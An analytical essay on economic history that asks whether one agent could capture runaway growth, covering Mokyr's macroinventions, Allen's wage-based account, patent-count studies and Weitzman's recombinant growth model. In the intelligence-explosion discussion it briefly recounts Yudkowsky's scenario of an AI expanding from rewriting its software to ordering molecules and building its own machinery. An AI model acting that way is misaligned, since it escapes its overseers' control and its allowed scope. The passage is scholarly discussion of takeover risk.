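# Macroinventions and the joining of unrelated fields: chance, investment and whether one agent can capture the growth

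## The claim and its terms

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, calls an invention like the early steam engine a macroinvention. The early engines drew their power from the pressure of the atmosphere, which natural philosophers had discovered only in the seventeenth century. No other source of power in use at the time worked on that principle, and engineers spent well over a century after that making the engines stronger and cheaper to run.

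Mokyr introduced the term "macroinvention" in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) for an invention in which "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent ..." (from nothing). Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, explains that Mokyr gave the two kinds different causes. People search for microinventions on purpose, guided by prices, wages and markets, while macroinventions are mostly lucky finds and respond only weakly to economic incentives. According to *Beyond the Margin*, Reason's review of his book, Mokyr counts the printing press and the weight-driven clock as macroinventions but the telephone and the light bulb as microinventions, because the last two came out of routine research and development.

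If the largest inventions arrive by luck, or from fields that nobody had thought to connect, it is hard to see how any one organisation could plan to own them. This bears on a dispute about AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, which could do the same again. He called this an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguished such an explosion from a general economic speed-up, which could happen without one. For example, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains, and output doubles within months although no worker is smarter than a person.

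The dispute is whether a single agent could go through an intelligence explosion and leave everyone else behind. An agent here is any actor with one set of aims, which could be an AI system, a company, a state or a closely coordinated group. Yudkowsky uses the word "agency" to include groups that act together. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) adds that it makes little difference whether the group is counted as a hundred agents or one, as long as the whole pursues its goals coherently.

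### The argument in five steps

The case against the single agent runs as follows.

1. Leaps in economic growth depend on macroinventions.
2. Macroinventions come from joining unrelated fields.
3. Spending concentrated in one field does not produce such joins.
4. An agent that grows by reinvesting in itself stays inside its own field.
5. So no single agent can capture the growth.

No known author defends all five steps. Each step has its own supporters, some of whom would reject the step before or after it. The closest match to the whole argument is a post on the forum LessWrong from about 2011, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. It compares intelligence to a searchlight for things nobody yet knows to look for. For an explosion to occur, each gain in intelligence would have to lengthen the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery, and according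 to the post, there is no reason to expect that. The post also argues that intelligence depends on dumb luck as much as evolution does when it comes to real novelty. But it doesn't discuss unrelated fields or offer a way to measure the distances its comparison depends on.

Clark (1993) raised that last weakness in *Economic growth in history and in theory*, a review of *The Lever of Riches*. Clark found the split between macro- and microinventions reasonable but the theory around it too general to be proved wrong, since Mokyr had quantified nothing. Each step therefore needs some possible observation that would count against it.

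The main source for the first step is Mokyr (1998), *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*. It argued that small local improvements run into diminishing returns and dead ends, so sustained progress takes "bold and radical departures". A technique typically starts with a macroinvention, improves through many microinventions, and then levels off until the next macroinvention. The same essay warned that "macroinvention" describes how far an invention stands from existing knowledge more than its effect on the economy. Medieval Europe invented the mechanical clock and movable type, but Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, doubts that such inventions moved total output by much. He puts growth at 0.15 to 0.20 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1.5 per cent or better afterwards. He also finds it easy to imagine that, even after the inventions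 of 1750 to 1800, Western economies could have settled down with coke-smelted iron and inefficient steam engines and gone little further. On his account, macroinventions may be necessary for a leap in growth but are far from sufficient.

Hanson doubts that they matter even that much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he described innovation as mostly a great many small things with an occasional bigger one. His example was the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small matching insights before they work, he said, which smooths the record further. He said his view would shift if he saw cases where one large innovation made a big difference to the performance of a whole system. In his blog post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation*, however, he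 treats changes in the way people innovate as very lumpy, even though the innovations themselves are not. An AI that does research would presumably be a change of that sort, so the locomotive record is a weaker guide to AI than it first looks.

### Ideas from nothing and ideas with parents

Hardly anyone disputes that inventions build on earlier ideas. Adam Smith wrote of combining "the most distant and dissimilar objects". In 1929 the historian Abbott Payson Usher, whom Mokyr quotes, wrote that the distinguishing feature of invention is the assembly of existing elements into a new whole, and the economist Martin Weitzman later built a growth model on recombination alone. These accounts are hard to reconcile with an idea that emerges more or less from nothing. If every invention recombines older ideas, then none lacks a precedent, and any invention that did come from nothing could not have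 come from joining fields.

In his 1998 essay, Mokyr argues that inventors combine the knowledge underlying techniques, and seldom the techniques themselves. A macroinvention draws on knowledge that is new or that nobody had yet used. The electric telegraph, for example, came from the laws of electricity and magnetism that Hans Christian Oersted and others had worked out, so its precedents were in physics, far from the couriers it replaced. This suggests that the 1990 definition still holds if "without a clear precedent" means without one among the techniques of the day.

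This rescue creates a difficulty for the second step. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells Weitzman's favourite example, in which Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of his light-bulb apparatus until he found a filament that worked. This is entirely recombination, yet Mokyr classes the bulb as a microinvention. So only the distance between the things combined, and not the act of combining them, could set macroinventions apart.

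Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccination raises the opposite problem. Mokyr counts it as a macroinvention, remote from anything then known, but it rested on little more than the observation that it worked, and it is hard to name the fields it joined (dairy lore and medicine, perhaps). At most, the second step looks true of some macroinventions. Researchers can test it on large collections of patents and scientific papers. The step fails if the most important ones draw on unusual combinations no more often than the rest. Any two fields look less unrelated once somebody has joined them, so the distance between them has to be measured as it stood beforehand.

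### Planned or accidental, near or distant, cheap or expensive

The third step of the argument concerns money. An invention may be planned or accidental, draw on neighbouring or distant fields, and be cheap or expensive to develop. Actual inventions combine these features in various ways, but people often treat the three contrasts as one. In the popular picture, a tinkerer's flash of insight comes by accident, costs little and draws on distant fields, while a company laboratory's steady output is planned, costs a lot and draws on neighbouring ones.

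One example is float glass, which manufacturers make by pouring molten glass onto a bath of molten metal, where it settles into a flat sheet. Clark tells how the British glassmaker Pilkington recruited a mechanical engineer called Alistair Pilkington in 1947. He was no relation, but his surname had caught the family's attention. Without it he would never have considered glassmaking, in which he had no training. He rose quickly to direct the firm's research and put most of its budget into the float process, which succeeded after many setbacks. The search was planned and expensive. The man who led it came from another field, and chance played a part in his hiring.

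Edison's search for a filament was planned and laborious, and it stayed within his own field. Farmers sowed clover because they had noticed that it helped the next crop, long before anyone knew about nitrogen in the soil. That discovery took little investment, came from within farming and was probably accidental. The early computer ENIAC is harder to classify as planned or accidental. The US Army paid a great deal for it to calculate the paths of shells, but its successors mostly did other things, a large result that was not part of the plan.

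Evidence about one contrast is easy to mistake for evidence about another. Mokyr's claim that macroinventions respond weakly to incentives is about planning and money. It leaves open whether a funder who spread money over several fields would do better. Similarly, a finding that breakthroughs join distant fields would not show that money cannot buy them, because a rich buyer might hire from both fields, much as Pilkington did without fully intending to.

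Scholars disagree about how much spending can achieve in general. Prospect's *A Culture of Growth*, a review of Mokyr's later book of that name, credits him with showing that the modern world grew rich through new ideas and not through the routine investment that put them into practice. Clark cites an opposing assumption from the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, that any society that invests enough in looking for new techniques will eventually find them. Robert Allen, Mokyr's chief opponent on the Industrial Revolution, also stresses incentives, namely high British wages and cheap coal. Clark does offer one case that supports the sceptics about money. The Soviet Union, one of the largest single agents in history, was good at accumulating physical capital but very poor at technical progress. This case is only suggestive, because investing in factories is different from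 investing in research.

Mokyr's 1998 essay describes research before the twentieth century as too haphazard to be called production, so the third step could have been true in 1750 and be false now. The clearest evidence against that step would be a macroinvention from within a single field that somebody set out to buy and succeeded in getting.

### Confinement and capture

The argument about AI depends mostly on the fourth step, which has the least support. The AI researcher François Chollet comes close to this step in the essay that MIRI answered. He argues that intelligence is always part of a broader system, and objects to picturing it as a "brain in jar" that can grow without limit whatever its situation. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about supplies, that an AI could not produce new computing hardware without the world economy. Both points may be right, but they don't establish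 the fourth step, because depending on others for chips doesn't confine an agent to one field of ideas, just as buying glassware doesn't confine a chemist to one.

Yudkowsky argues nearly the reverse, that a rational agency puts its resources wherever it expects the highest return. In his 2013 scenario, reinvestment drives an AI out of its original field. It first rewrites its own software, then moves into protein chemistry, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories and eventually builds its own molecular machinery. Whether confinement is plausible also depends on the agent's size. It is a fair guess for a narrow program, but a large state already has nearly every field within its borders. An AI system that found useful connections between distant fields without human guidance would be strong evidence against the step.

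A better reason to doubt the single agent may be that an actor with one set of aims could reject a good idea permanently. Having many judges would reduce that risk, even if every one of them knew everything in every field. Nuvolari recounts Mokyr's view that Europe gained from its political fragmentation, because an idea that failed to catch on in one country could still do so in another, while scholars corresponded across the borders.

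Hanson is the best-known defender of the conclusion. In Yudkowsky's rough paraphrase, which Hanson had not confirmed, no one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change this. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that a runaway AI would need three rare things at once: a sudden large advance, a technique that improves abilities of all kinds, and a powerful technique that one project keeps secret for long. He reaches the fifth step while rejecting the first. If progress consists of countless small pieces, nobody holds enough of them to get far ahead. Disproving the importance of macroinventions would therefore do little to support the claim that one agent could capture the growth.

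The five steps also leave a gap, because making an invention and profiting from it are different things. Mokyr's 2005 chapter observes that the producers of scientific knowledge almost never collect more than a tiny fraction of the benefit they create. This is a problem for an agent that hopes to profit from its own discoveries, but it helps one that makes none and exploits other people's faster than they can. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add the premise that the gains from new ideas spread too widely for anyone to capture. A project whose lead kept widening while its methods stayed secret would be evidence against that premise, as would a latecomer that earned more from other people's ideas than they did.

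## The Industrial Revolution: chance discovery or costly development?

Historians' fiercest argument about the roles of luck and money in invention concerns the Industrial Revolution. From about 1760, Britain gained machines to spin cotton, furnaces that smelted iron with coke instead of charcoal, and steadily better steam engines. Mokyr and Allen agree that new technology drove the change, but they disagree about where it came from, and so about whether anyone with enough money and a good enough reason could have developed it deliberately.

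### Inspiration and perspiration

Mokyr attributes macroinventions mostly to luck and microinventions to economic incentives, but he doesn't think the great ideas were enough on their own. In *Bottom-up or top-down?*, Mokyr (2017) says the famous inventors depended on hundreds of little-known artisans, who adapted their machines and made them more reliable. He also mentions a case that doesn't fit easily with his view that small improvements run out without radical ideas. Eighteenth-century British watchmaking made substantial, continuous productivity gains through small improvements, without any macroinvention.

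Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, takes the rival view that the ideas behind inventions with enormous consequences were often banal, and that the hard part was the research and development that turned them into working machines. He agrees with Edison, who joked that invention is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. Research and development costs money, and people pay for it only if they expect to earn the money back.

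By the eighteenth century, British wages were higher than almost anywhere else, and coal near the mines was very cheap. Allen traces this combination to a boom in foreign trade. London grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800, which kept workers scarce and pushed up the price of firewood until it paid to switch to coal. Delaunay Deslandes, the director of a French glassworks, could not see how English plate glass could compete with his, because English workers ate meat and drank beer while his own lived on soup. But coal cut the English works' fuel costs to a sixth of the French level. A machine that replaced labour with coal or capital could therefore be profitable in Britain but lose money in France, where nobody had a reason to develop it.

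Mokyr and Allen disagree partly because they define macroinvention differently. Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, divides invention into an idea, its development into something that will sell, and later improvements. Mokyr limits macroinvention to the idea and counts development as microinvention, while Allen includes development in macroinvention. So when Mokyr denies that prices govern macroinventions and Allen insists that they do, they contradict each other less than they appear to. They still disagree about development, which Mokyr attributes to British skill and knowledge and Allen to British wages and prices. Allen also treats usable ideas as plentiful, while Mokyr treats the best of them as scarce. A rich agent could obtain most inventions by spending enough if Allen is right, but would still have to wait for some of them if Mokyr is.

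### Steam

Allen does not call the steam engine banal, and it is the hardest of the famous inventions to describe that way. Its science began with Galileo, who noticed that suction pumps in mines would not lift water more than about thirty feet and suspected that the atmosphere had weight. His secretary, Evangelista Torricelli, weighed it with a mercury barometer. In 1672 Otto von Guericke of Magdeburg fitted a piston into a cylinder and pumped out the air, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down hard enough to raise a platform loaded with weights. Three years later Denis Papin made a vacuum without the air pump by filling the cylinder with steam and condensing it.

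Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was much the same apparatus with a mine pump in place of the weights. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and a beam raised the pump at the other end.

This is a nearly perfect example of a join between distant fields, the physics of air and the drainage of mines. The two were already connected, though, because Galileo had picked up the problem from mine drainage. The natural philosophers' answer came back to the mines decades later.

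Allen emphasizes that although the leading scientists were Italian, German and French, only Britain had a large use for the steam engine. Britain paid to develop the engine but got the physics behind it for free. It had the biggest mining industry in Europe, and the engine burned so much fuel that it was worth using mainly at coal mines, where it could run on coal the owners couldn't sell. Crafts points out that cheap coal is not the whole explanation. Belgium also had coal, and Allen has to appeal to the small size of its coal industry to explain why Belgium was different. The size of the market therefore explains some of what Allen's summary attributes to prices.

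In 1727 an early Newcomen engine burned 44 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. By 1847 improvements by John Smeaton, James Watt, Richard Trevithick, Arthur Woolf and many engineers in the Cornish mines had cut this by 93 per cent, to 3 pounds. Allen classes all of these improvements as microinventions, including Watt's separate condenser, which cooled the steam outside the cylinder so that the cylinder could stay hot.

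Cheap coal gave Britain a reason to develop the steam engine, but in Allen's account British engineers eventually destroyed that competitive advantage by making the engine more efficient. An engine that burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour was worth having only where coal cost next to nothing. At 3 pounds, the price of coal scarcely mattered, and any country could use one. This is a discouraging precedent for an agent that hopes to keep its growth to itself, although the process took more than a century and Britain did very well in the meantime.

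### Cotton

Allen takes his example of a banal idea from cotton spinning. A woman spinning by hand drew out a loose strand of cotton to thin it, and a turning spindle twisted it into yarn. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves built in Lancashire in the mid-1760s, did the same on a dozen spindles at once. One wheel turned all the spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps replaced the spinner's fingers.

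*The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007) describes how Hargreaves, an illiterate hand-loom weaver, developed the spinning jenny. He seems to have needed three years to perfect it, with support from a small merchant, Robert Peel. Allen doubts that the project cost more than £500, at a time when a weaver earned at most £50 a year.

According to a story that may be apocryphal, Hargreaves got the idea for the spinning jenny when he saw a toppled spinning wheel keep turning with its spindle upright. If the story is true, the idea was both banal and accidental. An idea can be obvious afterwards even if nobody could have produced it on request.

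Richard Arkwright's water frame, from the same decade, drew out the cotton with rollers and cost far more to develop. One of his investors, Jedediah Strutt, claimed in 1774 that the project had cost £13,000. Part of this presumably paid the clockmakers Arkwright hired over five years to design the gears that drove the rollers. People called that part of the machine "the clock work".

The clockmakers owed their skill to a problem unrelated to textiles. Sailors needed accurate clocks to work out their longitude. Christiaan Huygens invented the pendulum clock in 1656 while working on this problem, and later a coiled spring for watches. Neither kept good enough time at sea, but people on land bought them in great numbers, and the trade developed machines to cut small, precise metal gears. Southern Lancashire, close to the cotton industry, became a centre for making watch movements. Edmund Cartwright,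 who invented the power loom, drew some inspiration from automata, clockwork figures such as a duck that walked, ate and excreted for the French court.

Allen's leading examples of costly development therefore also joined separate fields. Arkwright paid to combine spinning with clockmaking, which was possible because earlier customers' spending had already built up the clock trade. This counts against the claim that concentrated spending does not join fields, because Arkwright concentrated on a single product but spent his money in whatever trade could help him.

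The claim that macroinventions come from distant fields also fits cotton poorly. Hargreaves's jenny drew on little that wasn't already in a spinner's cottage. The mule, on which the world's cotton industry relied in the nineteenth century, combined two inventions from cotton spinning. Samuel Crompton made it by adding Arkwright's rollers to the jenny.

A large budget did not guarantee success either. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul failed in their attempt at roller spinning in the 1740s, though they were said to have spent £50,000 to £60,000 on it, around four times what Strutt reported for Arkwright.

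### What a jenny earned

By the late 1780s Britain had over 20,000 jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. The French knew about the machine by 1771, when John Holker, an English exile and the French government's inspector of foreign manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to fetch one. The government promoted copies of it, but cottage spinners still didn't want them. Allen explained why.

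Suppose a woman spun on 250 days a year, for 40 per cent of a full day each time, or 100 full days in total. A jenny with 24 spindles roughly tripled what she could spin in an hour, so she could make the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67. At the English wage of 6.25 old pence a day, the saved time was worth about 417 pence a year. Repairs cost 84 pence a year, which left 333. The jenny cost 840 pence and lasted about ten years, so it earned her a return of 38 per cent a year. Other investments of the time paid about 15 per cent.

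In France, where the wage was equivalent to 4.66 pence a day and the jenny cost 1,450 pence, the same saving in time was worth only 311 pence a year. After 145 pence for repairs, the remaining 166 pence a year barely paid back the price of the machine over ten years, a return of 2.5 per cent. For India, Allen had to estimate the price of a jenny, and he calculated a return of minus 5.2 per cent. If it didn't pay French spinners to use the jenny even after someone else had invented it, no French investor had a reason to spend £500 on inventing one.

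Several of these inputs are educated guesses. For the repairs, for instance, Allen borrowed a figure from a hand-operated spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. Crafts took the calculation as it stood and swapped the wages and machine prices around, with these results:

| Yearly return on a jenny | At the English machine price | At the French machine price |
|---|---|---|
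| At the English wage | 38% | 13.5% |
| At the French wage | 24% | 2.5% |

The jenny would have been very profitable with French wages and English machine prices, but with English wages and French machine prices its return would have fallen just short of the usual 15 per cent. So expensive machines did more than cheap labour to keep the jenny out of France. The result also depends on how much a spinner used her machine. If she worked half of each day on 300 days a year, the return in France would rise to 18 per cent with no other change.

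Another of Crafts's calculations weakens Allen's argument more. At the English machine price, the jenny would have returned 15 per cent at a wage of only 3.75 pence. By Allen's own wage data, it would therefore have been profitable from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built it. Allen can point to the size of the market, since British cotton consumption grew from the middle of the eighteenth century and a bigger industry offered an inventor larger rewards. But a delay of a hundred years in finding a simple and profitable idea is also what Mokyr would expect.

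Other historians dispute the wages themselves. The blogger Pseudoerasmus, who surveys the dispute in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, doubts Allen's theory but finds flaws in the criticism too. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found in archives that women and children spinning at home earned about 4 pence a day, against the 8 or more that Allen assumed in his wider account. Using 4 pence in the jenny calculation gives a return of about 17 per cent, so the machine is still profitable, but only just. Pseudoerasmus objects that very few of their observations come from cotton or from Lancashire, and that lower British wages reveal little about the gap with France unless somebody also rechecks the French ones. Allen published a reply to Humphries and Schneider in 2020.

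Judy Stephenson found that the London building "wages" in Allen's data were the fees contractors charged, and that workers received at least 20 to 30 per cent less. With her correction, Paris wages in the third quarter of the century were about 62 per cent of London's, rather than about half. Allen answered that she had misjudged the contractors' margins. Pseudoerasmus found this unconvincing, because Allen used margins on whole jobs, including materials, while Stephenson's concerned labour alone. Her finding may still weaken Allen's argument less than it first appears to, since an employer deciding whether to buy a machine considers the full cost of labour, including the contractor's share.

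Gragnolati and colleagues asked Allen why a woman with a jenny would spin the same amount as before in less time, when she could spin more and earn more. If she spun more, the jenny would have been profitable in France as well. Allen replied that households aimed at a fixed level of consumption and worked only as long as that required. His reply is hard to reconcile with other historians' view that families of the period were working longer hours to afford new goods such as tea. For the jenny, at least, Allen's figures support his conclusion only under assumptions he has not established.

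### Counting patents

Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, studied all 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850 rather than arguing from single machines. They scored each patent on how often the technical and legal literature of the period referred to it, how many of ten modern reference works listed it, and how many of nine biographical sources listed its inventor. They adjusted the scores for decade and industry, combined them into one index, and classed the top 0.5 per cent, about 65 patents, as macroinventions. Watt's condenser ranked first, although Allen regards it as an improvement rather than a macroinvention.

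An index like this measures importance and fame, whereas Mokyr defined macroinventions by their novelty. These qualities overlap. The word "new" appears in the titles of 23 per cent of the top patents and fewer than 10 per cent of the rest, and the list includes John Barber's gas turbine, a radical idea that no one could exploit with the technology of the day.

The main test is whether macroinventions cluster in time. If they arrive by luck, independently of one another and at a steady rate, the number per year should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, μ. If they cluster, perhaps because one invention leads to the next or because good years encourage investors, the yearly numbers will vary more than that. The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation. Its variance is μ(1 + αμ), where α measures the clustering and is zero if there is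 none.

Nuvolari and colleagues fitted both distributions to the 151 yearly counts. They could not reject an α of zero for macroinventions but decisively rejected it for microinventions, whose high or low counts tended to persist from year to year. The count of microinventions also moved with GDP, while the count of macroinventions showed no significant link to it. They concluded that the timing of macroinventions is consistent with a large role for serendipity, as Mokyr had proposed.

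The contrast is weaker than it sounds because macroinventions are so rare, averaging 0.43 a year against 87 for patents as a whole. With a straight-line trend over time, the estimate of α was higher for macroinventions (0.13) than for microinventions (0.06). The macroinvention estimate fell almost to zero only with a curved trend. At 87 patents a year, an α of 0.06 makes the variance about six times the mean, which is easy to spot. At 0.43 a year, the same α raises the variance by less than 3 per cent, which is too little to detect in 151 yearly counts. Macroinventions could therefore cluster just as strongly as microinventions and this test would miss it.

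Nuvolari and colleagues describe macroinventions as arriving at a constant rate, but their models show a significant change in the rate. In the model with a curved trend, the expected number rises from about one every forty years in 1700 to roughly three every four years soon after 1800, and then declines. Macroinventions could have become much more likely over the eighteenth century because knowledge grew, as Mokyr would say, or because of the incentives that Allen describes, which also built up over decades. A slow change in incentives would appear in the data as a trend and leave the timing within each decade looking random.

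Even a perfectly random pattern of inventions over time would be only indirect evidence of serendipity. Telephone calls reach an exchange in a roughly Poisson pattern, although every caller dials on purpose. Similarly, if many investors each funded a deliberate project and nobody knew which would succeed or when, the successes would arrive at random. The test covers only the timing of inventions, so it cannot show whether any particular inventor was looking for what he found.

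The same study tested two of Allen's claims, about what macroinventions were like and who made them. He had said that they saved labour. From short descriptions of the 34 macroinventions patented before 1800, the researchers judged that 13 (38 per cent) saved labour in practice, compared with 15 per cent of all patents in an earlier count by the historian Christine MacLeod. This favours Allen, but the sample is small and MacLeod's count began in 1660. Only one of the 34 descriptions listed saving labour as an aim, though inventors had reason not to state it. Hargreaves's neighbours, for example, broke into his house and destroyed his jenny. About half of the macroinventions were machines, compared with little more than a fifth of the microinventions, and this accounts for most of the difference in labour saving. Nuvolari and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether high wages caused the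 turn to machinery.

In the patent data, outsiders to a trade had no significant advantage in producing macroinventions, while being an engineer roughly tripled the odds. These results don't support Allen's further claim that macroinventions typically came from outsiders because they were freer to imagine something different.

This is mildly disappointing evidence on the joining of fields, since one would expect outsiders to bring in ideas from elsewhere. But the measure is rough. It counts patentees as outsiders only if their occupation clearly had no connection with the invention, and it groups the many who called themselves gentlemen or esquires with the insiders. It also covers patentees but not the people they hired, so it misses Arkwright's clockmakers. And an engineer who builds machinery for mines one year and for mills the next may carry more ideas between trades than most outsiders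 do.

Patent records omit some famous inventions. Crompton never patented the mule, and Henry Maudslay never patented his lathe. Estimates put the patenting rate at 60 to 80 per cent for important inventors, against about 11 per cent for inventions in general, so the sample of macroinventions is probably more complete than the sample of small inventions. But it contains only 65 macroinventions, so a few missing cases matter.

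### American inventors

Khan and Sokoloff (1993), in *Schemes of Practical Utility*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the United States. They studied 160 "great inventors" whom biographical dictionaries and histories credited with an important invention between 1790 and 1846, and traced their patents up to 1865. These patents rose and fell with the economy, much as ordinary patents did. They also came disproportionately from places with good access to markets. Up to 1825, southern New England had about 12 per cent of the population but 43 per cent of the great inventors' patents.

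Few of the 160 seem to have owed their success to a single stroke of luck. Nearly two-thirds went on patenting for more than ten years, and 64 per cent made their first major invention in the industry where they already worked. William Crompton, for instance, was a textile worker who identified two defects in existing looms and designed a loom without them.

The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Khan and Sokoloff included all 1,178 patents that their inventors took out, most of which cannot have been great inventions. If the minor patents followed the market, the total would too, even if the great inventions did not. Nuvolari and colleagues isolated the most important patents, which left them with very few. Mokyr's claim about incentives has therefore not been well tested in either Britain or the United States.

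The American Civil War comes closer to an experiment, because demand changed suddenly. Of the 41 great inventors still active in 1861, a third worked on military inventions, and for most of them this was a major change of direction. Between 1858 and 1865 the group produced 81 such inventions, 70 per cent of all their military inventions since 1790. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, had previously specialised in farm machinery. This is good evidence that money and need can redirect inventors, even into fields new to them, but weaker evidence that money and need can produce radical ideas, since many of the 81 inventions were presumably improvements to guns and cartridges.

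### After Mokyr's Nobel Prize

Nuvolari returned to the dispute in 2026, when he reassessed Mokyr's work after the prize. Like Crafts, he thinks historians may come to see the two accounts as complementary. In this view, Britain needed both the ability to invent and improve techniques, which Mokyr studies, and an economy that made them profitable to use, as Allen emphasizes.

The 2021 study had already suggested something similar, that prices and wages determine where inventors search, while chance affects who finds something there. It added that inventors often needed engineering skill as well. Watt had his idea for the condenser on a Sunday walk in May 1765, then needed more than ten years of experiments to turn it into a satisfactory engine. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's atmospheric railway, which used air pressure to move trains, failed despite heavy investment. The proposal is sensible,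 but these two examples illustrate it more than they test it. Nuvolari also cites the 2021 study, which he co-wrote, as confirming the role of serendipity, but 65 patents are too few to confirm it.

Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) credits Mokyr with showing that innovations keep following one another only if people can explain scientifically why they work, and with stressing that society must be open to new ideas. Neither point depends on macroinventions being accidental, so his Nobel prize does not establish that they were.

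Nuvolari observes that Mokyr's recent work with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda gives a growing role to mechanical skill. They found that industry in Britain often took off in counties where wages were relatively low but skilled mechanics were plentiful. They also argue that high wages need not make labour expensive if workers produce correspondingly more. Both points count against Allen's explanation, but they give little support to chance either, because employers can hire skilled mechanics, as Arkwright did with his clockmakers.

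## How combining ideas produces growth, and what limits it

Arkwright's water frame and Crompton's mule both combined existing techniques. Several economists have built models of growth in which every new idea is a combination of old ones. Combinations multiply faster than the ideas that go into them, so an agent with more ideas than its rivals might increase its lead. But a larger stock of ideas may be worth very little if money for testing runs out before the combinations do.

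Teng, an economist at Yale, traces the approach to Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (published in English in 1934), which argued that "new combinations" of existing ingredients drive development. In 1993 Paul Romer pointed out that a children's chemistry set allows more mixtures than the universe has atoms. Brian Arthur's *The Nature of Technology* (2009) describes technologies as combinations of earlier ones that in turn become parts of later ones. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) places Romer, Weitzman and Arthur among the optimists about growth, who point to the ever-expanding number of possible combinations. Weitzman's own model, however, shows why growth eventually stops depending on that number.

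### Weitzman's model

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to the way an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restated his model in a few formulas.

A society with *A* useful ideas can form *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs, because each idea can pair with any of the *A* − 1 others and the order doesn't matter. The society has already tried the pairs it could form in the previous period, so the number of new pairs, *H*, is the number possible now minus the number possible then.

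Trying a pair takes money. If the society produces *Y* and spends a share *s* of it on research, it has *sY*/*H* for each of the *H* new pairs. The chance that a pair turns into a useful idea is π(*sY*/*H*), which is zero without spending and rises as spending rises, though extra money may help less and less. The society therefore gains *H* × π(*sY*/*H*) new ideas in the period. These join the stock and form new pairs.

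*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a simpler version in which 1 per cent of pairs succeed and every test costs $1 million. Starting from 100 ideas, and rounding down, the process runs as follows:

| Round | Ideas in stock | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
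| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The United States produced $21 trillion in 2020. Round 5 would have cost less than a tenth of that, but round 6 would have cost more than seven years of the country's entire output. From round 6 on, money limits how many pairs can be tested. Spending all US output on testing would cover 21 million pairs a year and yield 210,000 new ideas, whether there were 153 million pairs to test or 153 billion.

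The formulas give the same result. When *H* is very large, little money is available for each pair, and the chance of success is roughly proportional to that money. It is about π′(0) × *sY*/*H*, where π′(0) is the chance of success per dollar when spending is close to zero. Multiplying by the *H* pairs cancels *H* and leaves π′(0) × *sY* new ideas. The number of new ideas is then proportional to research spending, and each idea costs 1/π′(0) on average. Output grows with the stocks of ideas and capital, research spending grows with output, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth. The growth rate depends on the share of output that people save and the share they spend on research.

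Weitzman had noticed that a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion resembles economic history. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman got the same curve in 2019 by modelling people who tinker at random and keep whatever works. They concluded that an industrial revolution was inevitable somewhere, at some point, perhaps regardless of local institutions. If so, Mokyr and Allen are arguing only about why it happened in Britain in the eighteenth century, and a different country with different wages would eventually have had one. But many other processes produce a curve that is flat and then steep, so the shape is weak evidence for random tinkering.

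Weitzman fixed the share of output that goes to research. Tsur and Zemel let the society choose it and found that a growing society eventually spends a constant share. They also found that a society that starts with too little capital for its stock of ideas eventually stagnates, because research never yields enough to be worth continuing. Of two societies with the same ideas but different amounts of capital, one could therefore keep growing while the other stagnates. This is the closest the model comes to one agent outgrowing the others, and the cause is greater wealth rather than a better supply of combinations. The model also leaves out imitation, so a stagnating society cannot copy what a growing one discovers.

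All of this depends on the chance of success per dollar staying the same as knowledge accumulates. In Weitzman's analysis, growth can stop altogether if ideas become harder to combine, and it can become infinite if they become easier to combine. The model doesn't show which case is more realistic, although measured research productivity has been falling.

### Counting pairs

Weitzman doesn't group ideas by field, but suppose the 100 ideas belong to ten fields with ten ideas each. Each field contains 45 pairs, so 450 of the 4,950 pairs are within a field. The other 4,500 join ideas from two different fields.

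Suppose there are 100 ideas, divided equally among ten fields, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. An agent confined to one field can form 45 of them, less than 1 per cent. An agent that holds five fields, half of all the ideas, can form 1,225, about a quarter. In general, the share of pairs an agent can form is roughly the square of its share of the ideas. If two rivals hold half the ideas each, they can form 2,450 pairs in total. The remaining 2,500 need one idea from each rival, so a merger would more than double the number of pairs they could try.

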